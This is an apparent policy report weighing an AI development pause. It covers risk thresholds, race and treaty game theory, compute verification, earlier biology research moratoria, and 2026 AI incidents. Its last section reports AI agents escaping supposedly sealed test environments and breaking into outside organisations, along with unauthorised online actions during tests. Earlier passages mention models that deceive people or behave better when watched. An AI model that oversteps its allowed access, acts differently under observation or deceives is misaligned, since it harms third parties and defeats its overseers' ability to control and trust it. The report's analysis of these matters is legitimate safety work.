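Agreement on the size of the risk would settle only some of these disputes. For example, four people with different assumptions might be considering a two-year pause. Three would support it only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points, or one point per year of delay. Some people use this yearly standard in online discussions about AI safety, and it is slightly more than the share of the world's population that dies each year. The fourth person cares more about future generations and requires a reduction of only 0.2 points for the two-year pause.

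| What the person believes about the pause | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes a third of the danger | 0.33 points: oppose | 3.3 points: support | 16.7 points: support |
| It removes a twentieth of the danger | 0.05 points: oppose | 0.5 points: oppose | 2.5 points: support |
| It removes a twentieth, but future generations count heavily | 0.05 points: oppose | 0.5 points: support | 2.5 points: support |
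| It adds a tenth to the danger, because a careless rival takes the lead | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

If all four people agree that the risk is 10 percent, two support the pause and two oppose it. The first and second disagree about what a pause achieves, while the second and third disagree only about values. A higher risk estimate could persuade the second person to support a pause. It would make the fourth more opposed, because the fourth expects a pause to raise the risk by a tenth of its current level, and that increase is larger when the risk is higher.

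The real disputes can be sorted in the same way. Soares's dispute with people who put the risk near 1 percent is largely about the risk level, and would narrow a good deal if they agreed on a number. Irving and Amodei's argument over whether good behaviour carries over to stronger models is also partly about the risk level. But even if they shared an estimate, they could still disagree about how much researchers would learn during a pause.

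Most of the critics' objections are about what a pause would achieve. Belrose's point about feedback, the fear of losing investment and the suspicion of a cartel don't depend on how dangerous AI is, so they would apply even if everyone agreed on the risk. Hodak's objection is partly of this kind, since it concerns what enforcement would take, but it is also about values. Two people could agree on how much surveillance a ban requires and how many lives it might save, and still disagree about whether they would accept living under it.

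How much weight to give cures for people now alive and whether to require public consent are also questions of values. The 2025 signatories want strong public support as well as scientific agreement on safety. Someone who shares that view could oppose superintelligence even if the risk were close to zero, believing that a few companies have no right to change everyone's life without asking. A person who thinks adults should be free to develop new technology might accept a risk that most voters would reject.

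People can act before they settle all of this. One participant in those online discussions thinks that even the strict standard of one point a year would justify massive spending on safety and, probably, a delay of about ten years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability. In the meantime, people could use AI at about the level of top human experts, under careful control, perhaps to reduce ongoing deaths. The participant thinks the standard would not justify the much longer pause that MIRI discusses, but sees only about a 7 percent chance that the world will come close to doing what it does justify. If the participant is right about what the standard justifies, people who disagree about a twenty-year ban could still agree on a much larger safety budget and the means to slow down.

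## Whether a pause can hold between rival companies and countries

Unlike spending on safety research, a pause depends on others joining, and every developer near the frontier may gain by cheating. Economists have modelled races between AI companies and between countries to study when restraint lasts. In most of their models, it lasts only if all sides take the danger seriously or inspectors catch cheating in time.

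### What one country can do alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a game in which two countries each choose to pause or continue AI development. The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the most powerful AI and the cost of development. Gan chose the numbers for illustration.

| | Country B pauses | Country B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country A pauses | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
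| Country A continues | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

A and B each get more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1.0 each, although a joint pause would give them 2.5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if both rivals continue, 20 percent if only one does, and 10 percent if neither does. If A paused alone, it would halve the danger but still end up worse off, because B would gain control of the technology. If the danger came only from the world's most advanced model, A's pause might not reduce it at all and would only change who leads.

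A safety budget works differently. In a race, each country's payoff is

(1 − 0.40) × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

where 3 is the value of surviving with an even chance of control and 0.8 is the cost of development. Suppose A pays for research that lowers the 40 percent to 35, and developers in both countries use the findings. Each country's payoff rises to 1.15, so A gains if the research costs it less than 0.15.

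B gains the same 0.15 without spending anything, so both countries have a reason to spend too little. Research that costs 0.2 would be worth 0.3 to the two together but only 0.15 to each, so neither would fund it alone. The benefit also depends on B's developers adopting the findings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

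### When mutual restraint is stable

An agreement to pause can hold in Gan's game if four conditions are met:

1. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race.
2. Inspectors are likely enough to catch secret development in time that it doesn't pay.
3. A country that discovers cheating would really restart its own programme.
4. Monitoring costs each country no more than it gains from the agreement.

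The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A cheat gets 3.2 if nobody notices and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. If the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating pays no better than complying when

*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 = 2.5

which gives a *q* of about 32 percent. Inspectors who would catch only one cheat in three can therefore deter a government that calculates this way.

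They protect much less against a government that cheats anyway, since it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, the most either country would pay would give only a 49 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, even at the start of the pause.

Whether a pause holds also depends on how dangerous the governments think AI is. If both thought that a country developing AI alone faced more than a 34 percent chance of catastrophe, instead of 20 percent, the payoff from cheating would be below 2.5 even without inspectors. Each would then pause if it trusted the other to do so. But a high risk can undermine the third condition, because a country that expects a race to end in disaster may not resume development when it catches its rival cheating, and the rival knows this.

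Researchers disagree about whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. A mathematical model from RAND, an American research institute, suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China undervalue waiting because each sees coming second as a threat to its existence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a country that slows down may lead its opponents to show some restraint too, a possibility that Gan's table leaves out.

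### Races between companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more into speed and the risk rises.

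They also find that in a large enough market, companies race to achieve AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. A company may have reason to race if it expects a rival to build AGI anyway, since it would then suffer any disaster without a chance at the profits. Warning such a company about the danger might change nothing, because it already expects a net loss. The possible remedies in the model include fewer companies, limits on resources and ways for companies to make binding commitments.

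Companies can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can at any time change how fast they develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible when the leading AI model gets ahead of safety knowledge.

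The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two amounts of profit growth:

| Danger of racing | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Less than the extra growth both companies get when both race | They race |
| More than that, but less than the growth a company loses by slowing down alone | They may race or both keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects |
| More than a company loses by slowing down alone | They can keep to a safe pace, and racing at all times is no longer stable |

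Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. One version of the model assumes the danger is the same however far companies go beyond the safe level. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed, the boundaries in the table are 0.5 and 1.0 for one set of profit assumptions. At nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A danger of 0.3 would lead to a race in the first case but could not sustain a constant race in the second. A safety budget may therefore help a pacing agreement hold, as well as making models safer.

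Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If companies can hide a new model until they release it, a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. If the safe pace is half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months before release, that lead would equal three months of development at top speed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators inside the companies could make pacing easier to sustain by revealing progress sooner. Amodei has proposed such evaluators, and they could help in this way even if they don't make any model safer.

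The model assumes that both companies agree on the danger and that safety advances however much they spend on it. It also suggests that delaying a pause is risky. If AI has already moved far beyond the safe level, the leader may prefer to keep racing because it would lose too much during a pause long enough for safety to catch up.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing companies with and without a common limit on capability research. Without the limit, the companies put half of their compute into capability research and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, the figure from Gan's earlier papers. The limit that would be best for them jointly cuts that share to 0.06 percent, lengthens development from 18 to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent.

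If only one company adopts that limit, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent. One company's restraint therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would. That is still a large reduction, but it depends on the assumption that each company creates its own share of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced AI system, so a trailing company that slows down alone doesn't directly reduce the risk.

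In Gan's model, companies also respond to better safety research by racing faster. If the research became a quarter more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 percent once the companies speed up. Losing about a quarter of the benefit counts against funding safety research without limiting speed, although most of the benefit remains. Gan may overestimate the loss, because the model leaves out the revenue that companies give up when they move chips from customers to research.

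Companies could also slow down by publishing all their capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in the model they all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would probably publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### Races between countries

A leading country can pause alone for only a limited time. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. It needs more than six months because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

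A 12-month pause by the leading country, with continued safety research, lowers the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere. If the trailing country keeps developing AI after the leader finishes, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 percent. If both countries pause for 24 months, the probability is 7 percent under the first assumption and 79 percent under the second. So even a pause that everyone obeys may achieve little if one country resumes with poor safety methods.

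Sharing safety research can do much more in combination with a pause, as these probabilities show for the case where both countries finish.

| | The follower relies on its own weaker safety research | It also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 99% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months | 94% | 47% |

A slowdown at the wrong time can increase the risk. If the follower keeps racing and the first to finish can end the danger, the monthly risk ceiling from Gan's earlier paper raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, which gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous stage too.

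A joint pause has another problem, which Gan calls the agreement clock. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start needs 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 after two. The other side has less time to respond, so monitoring must become more intensive until it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example of a planned 36-month pause, this happens in month 18.9.

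| Change to the example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| A country needs two months to restart development | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Until month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Until month 25.5 |
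| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |
| The game uses the catastrophe probabilities from Gan's full scenario | Only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

A negotiator can't use these dates to predict how long a treaty would last, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring costs. Gan also assumes that a follower that cheats wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still finishes first. If finishing first is what matters, the follower has much less to gain from cheating.

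Gan's model shows why a pause on training may also need a limit on new chips and data centres. If compute stopped growing, a cheat would not catch up any faster later in the pause than at the start.

### What inspectors could see

Under the plan from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in the audited data centres.

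Chips are probably the easiest part of a pause to check. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones, so inspectors could compare its records with what they find. A data centre with 100,000 such chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of power, and satellites can spot its buildings and cooling equipment. Smuggled chips and chips sold before inspectors started counting would be harder to trace.

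It is harder to know what the chips are doing. Companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so a cheat could hide a training run in a data centre that also serves customers. Inspectors would need records from the chips or from equipment attached to them. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They warned that many of the technologies don't exist yet or still need serious testing.

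Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because a few researchers can develop them on a few computers. Inspectors also can't easily separate safety work from capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was both, and a country could describe similar research as safety work during a pause. This is a problem for the matched safety research in Gan's example, which extends the agreement only if each side can verify what the other is doing.

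Inspectors would also have to find smaller projects as algorithms improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued through a three-year pause, a training run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 4,400 at the end. Its power use would fall from roughly 150 megawatts to 7, which is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. A treaty could lower its limit each year, but that would strengthen the surveillance objection.

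Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets, so a government might refuse them even if it intends to comply. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include this risk.

### The political position at the end of 2026

The main American agreement among AI companies doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

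Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. The accord's audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every company in the model raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would race faster. The auditors could also make pacing easier if they told rivals about hidden progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

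Trump's administration argues that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. The new Congress takes office in January, but the legal limits Amodei wants on the speed of AI development would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

An agreement with China to slow AI development also looks distant. Even the AI Futures Project's plan, meant to show how one could work, has the two countries reaching a deal in 2029 and pausing in 2035. One expert thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). AI chips are harder to restrict than missiles in one respect, because companies everywhere want them for ordinary business.

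### How much weak enforcement matters

Weak enforcement reduces the expected benefit of a pause, and the size of that effect depends on what happens when the pause fails. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the risk by one percentage point if it holds but raises it by half a point if a rival cheats. If the chance that it holds is *h*, the expected reduction is

*h* × 1 − (1 − *h*) × 0.5

percentage points. The earlier break-even table put the cost of a one-year pause, including lost growth, at 0.26 points. The pause would then need about a 51 percent chance of holding to be worthwhile. A government that expected the same benefit but thought China would probably cheat should reject it.

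This is a strong argument against relying on a long treaty that nobody can verify, but a much weaker one against a short pause by American companies, because the US government can inspect their data centres and punish violations without China's consent. The US lead would limit how long such a pause could last, though better security could extend it. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds about three months to the follower's catch-up time.

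Weak enforcement is also a good reason to fund verification research now. Suppose better monitoring would raise the chance that the pause holds from 40 to 70 percent. At 40 percent the pause isn't worth its cost, but at 70 percent its benefits exceed the cost by 0.29 points, or about $10 trillion on the earlier figures. Even with only a 5 percent chance that governments would ever use it, the monitoring would have an expected value of about $500 billion. The inputs are guesses, but this estimate could be 100 times too high and still justify spending several billion dollars.

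Governments can prepare a pause before this research is finished. Each year of delay adds unmonitored chips to the world's stock and lets smaller projects train dangerous models, so verification may never be perfect. Governments could start by counting chips and requiring companies to report large training runs, while engineers develop the tools a longer agreement would need.

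## What earlier research moratoria achieved

Scientists have stopped dangerous research before, and supporters of an AI pause often cite these cases as proof that restraint is possible. The closest precedents come from biology: recombinant DNA in 1974, gain-of-function research on viruses in 2014, and mirror bacteria since 2024. In all three cases, scientists or funders held back without a treaty or inspectors, but none involved commercial and national rivalry comparable to that over AI.

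### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to do this and put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that bacteria carrying the wrong genes could transmit cancer. Nobody had fallen ill, so this fear was based only on reasoning about what might happen.

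The biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974 to discuss the problem. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The request had no legal force and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

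The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the research should resume with safeguards that matched the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these safeguards into formal guidelines in 1976. The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, and private companies could follow them voluntarily.

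Researchers learned most of what they needed to know only after the moratorium ended. They found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists tested the original fear directly. In a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval.

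The moratorium gave scientists time to agree on safe conditions for tests. But the reassuring evidence came from those tests, and a ban that lasted until someone proved the research safe would have prevented the tests.

The remaining guidelines have lasted for half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research.

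### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can recognise similar changes in nature and prepare vaccines. In 2011, two groups disclosed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu studies. Biosecurity experts estimated that an escape could kill up to 40 million people, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year.

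In 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents. One laboratory may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and another sent out flu samples contaminated with H5N1. Neither accident involved an enhanced virus or started an outbreak. But together with the ferret experiments, they were better evidence of danger than Berg's group had, because the dangerous viruses already existed and well-equipped laboratories had made serious mistakes.

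On 17 October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) applied to projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Tests on natural strains could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted 10 of them.

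The government imposed this pause by stopping its funding, without outlawing any experiment or sending inspectors. This worked because the laboratories depended on federal grants. A company or a foreign government could still have paid for the same experiments.

The pause lasted three years and two months. In that time, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and in 2016 its biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The health department would now review projects before funding them if they were likely to create, transfer or use any enhanced pathogen that could cause a severe pandemic, not only the three groups of viruses covered by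 the pause.

That arrangement did not end the dispute, which grew after Covid because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. By then agencies had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. Critics thought many of these were poor targets for suspension, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

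The U.S. government's new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July 2026, ends federal funding for seven kinds of enhancement when the result could do serious harm. An independent board reviews borderline projects, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency had written detailed rules. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, stopping that research would take further legislation.

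Even some scientists who want tighter control dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that he would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). People who would rather fund AI safety work than pause research make a similar argument.

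The 2014 pause and the 2025 suspension had no fixed end date and were to continue until officials finished a new policy. That took more than three years the first time and over a year the second. The pause on advanced AI in Sanders and Casar's bill would also last until a regulator had working rules. If that took as long, the pause could have far greater downsides than its supporters expect.

### Mirror bacteria

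Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules, and some may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of such molecules. Nobody has built one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that some scientists think it is more than ten years away.

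In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. Their case, set out in a 299-page technical report, runs roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it.
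3. It could still find enough food to multiply.
4. An escaped mirror bacterium could therefore spread through many ecosystems and kill large numbers of people, animals and plants, with no way to remove it.

The argument draws on established biology and on experiments with mirror-image molecules, but nobody has observed a mirror organism. The third step is open to doubt. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium could initially use fewer nutrients, although scientists could engineer it to use more. According to KZ24's Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have also pointed out that the reversed structure might help the bacterium hide from the immune system but make it worse at infecting cells.

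No authority imposed the moratorium on mirror life, and little research was under way for it to stop. Some of the scientists who issued the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves but gave it up. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they did not believe anyone else was still trying to build a mirror bacterium. Research on individual mirror-image molecules continues.

Several organisations have since acted on the scientists' warning. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, ECOticias reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct as a step towards government action. The July 2026 US policy on dangerous research also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which brought a federal funding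 ban 19 months after the warning. No country has yet outlawed the work altogether.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue for stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. They reject waiting for warning signs before tightening the rules, because the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. They also recommend working openly with China from the start, since an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent.

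The moratorium on creating mirror life has not yet faced a serious test, because no one is able to create it yet. That may change, as the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to do so is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

### How much evidence was enough

| Case | Evidence of danger at the start | What people gave up | Length | What followed |
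|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A plausible argument, no known harm | Two types of experiment | About seven months | Safety rules, later relaxed |
| Gain-of-function research | Enhanced viruses, and accidents with other pathogens | Federal funding for 21 projects, 10 of them later exempted | Three years and two months | Case-by-case review, then a wider funding ban |
| Mirror bacteria | Theory, with no such organism in existence | A long-term goal that nobody could yet reach | No end date | Refusals to fund, and a US funding ban |

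The weakest evidence was enough to stop research when scientists had the least to lose. They gave up mirror bacteria on theoretical grounds alone. The gain-of-function pause had better evidence behind it but still caused years of argument, because researchers lost work they considered valuable. This pattern roughly fits the principle of proportionality, under which greater sacrifices require stronger evidence.

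The break-even sum shows how large the difference in cost can be. Suppose that giving up mirror bacteria costs Americans $1 billion in lost discoveries. On the earlier figures, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by

$1 billion / $34 trillion per point ≈ 0.00003 points

or three chances in ten million. A one-year AI pause, including 30 years of lost growth, had to lower the risk by about 0.26 points, which is almost 9,000 times as much. The mirror-bacteria case is therefore a good precedent for acting on theory when stopping is nearly free. It doesn't show that the same kind of evidence would justify stopping frontier AI.

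Supporters of an AI pause can reply that some current models already deceive people, but part of their case still concerns models that nobody has built.

### Whether Asilomar was a success

MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study by Katja Grace, examined whether scientists at Asilomar had foreseen a danger and reduced it, and what AI researchers might learn from them. A 2017 AI conference held at the same site by the Future of Life Institute produced a list of principles but no moratorium.

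Admirers of the moratorium on recombinant DNA research point out that scientists stopped voluntarily, agreed on rules and resumed their work without a known disaster. A commentary republished by the Center for Genetics and Society says the moratorium was unprecedented "but it worked". Paul Berg also considered the Asilomar meeting a success and contrasted it with later disputes over genetically modified food, in which the public never came to trust the scientists.

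Critics say the scientists at Asilomar mainly protected their own authority. A later essay, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and says its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Some historians object that the participants treated a public question as a technical one. The discussions covered how to contain bacteria but largely left out biological weapons and human genetic engineering.

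One of the few non-scientists at the Asilomar conference later brought many of its leaders back to discuss whether it could be repeated. He recalled in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* that they agreed it had succeeded only because the organisers limited the discussion to safety. The narrow agenda that critics dislike may therefore have made agreement possible.

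It did not satisfy everyone even then. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council let them resume the next year, after a panel of residents recommended extra safeguards. Some scientists instead came to think the whole alarm had been a mistake, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

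The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Asilomar was a good way to restart valuable research under rules that most scientists accepted, but it is poor evidence that a moratorium can prevent a catastrophe, because the catastrophe that scientists feared was probably always unlikely.

### What the cases cannot show

Nobody knows what would have happened without these pauses. In the gain-of-function case, the absence of a disaster reveals little because the estimated yearly risk per laboratory was small. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, thought the risk was far lower.

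Eleven projects stayed on hold for up to three years and two months, or about 35 project-years. Even if all of them had been as dangerous as Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate, which is surely too pessimistic, the chance that they would have caused a pandemic was

1 − 0.999³⁵ ≈ 3.4 percent

Even without a pause, there would then have been a 96.6 percent chance of no pandemic. A pause that prevented nothing would therefore most likely look the same afterwards as one that removed a large expected loss. The same would be true of an AI moratorium.

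Research moratoria are few, and people tend to remember the ones that worked. In 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although an international summit had called such an attempt irresponsible three years earlier. AI companies kept training stronger models after a 2023 open letter called for a pause. Counting these failures would make voluntary restraint look much less reliable.

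The fields that stopped were small. About 150 people at Asilomar could represent much of recombinant DNA research, and many of them knew each other. Grace's team wrote to nearly 20,000 AI researchers for its 2024 survey, and even if they all agreed to stop, their agreement would not bind the companies and governments that own the chips. A few company leaders could still slow frontier AI considerably, as Irving argues, but they compete with each other.

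Business interest in recombinant DNA was also only beginning in 1974, so little commercial money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique that November, while the moratorium was in force, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A few years later, a request to stop might have met much stronger resistance. AI companies already have large revenues and investments to protect. They also don't depend on research grants, so a government couldn't stop them simply by withholding funds, as the US government did with some gain-of-function research in 2014.

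An AI pause would also differ in how people could learn that it was safe to resume. Biologists in 1975 mostly knew how to design the tests they needed. The NIH scientists could test bacteria in a sealed laboratory and trust the result, because bacteria don't act differently when they are being watched. The o3 results suggest that an AI model might behave better when it is being watched, so a pause on AI may need a new kind of test before it can end.

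Voluntary restraint is likely to be harder for AI than it was for biology, but an enforced limit could be easier to police as long as frontier training needs huge data centres, because a large training run is harder to hide than an experiment in an ordinary laboratory.

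## What AI incidents and pauses up to 2026 show

No AI company stopped training when the 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. According to Park, writing in the trade publication Forkast, no frontier laboratory halted its largest training effort over safety until August 2026. By then, AI models from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### A withdrawn pledge and a summer of break-ins

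In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Senator Sanders quoted the withdrawn promise back to the company in September 2026.

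The change fits the race models, in which a company that pauses alone falls behind, but it leaves little of the original promise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic's policy will seldom require it to pause.

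The incidents began to come out five months later. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment the company believed was sealed. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected the agents to stay inside.

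That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An outside testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake, while Claude had been told in the test instructions that it had none. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a separate test, using access that the testers had given it on purpose.

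Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their models too. Google's happened in May, but the company revealed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What stopped, and for how long

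Several of the restrictions below concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers call the tasks and their scoring systems "environments". Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities.

| Who acted, in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Work done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
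| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | Rebuilt its checks and repaired faulty tasks |
| US government, 12 June | A suspected way around a safeguard | Foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
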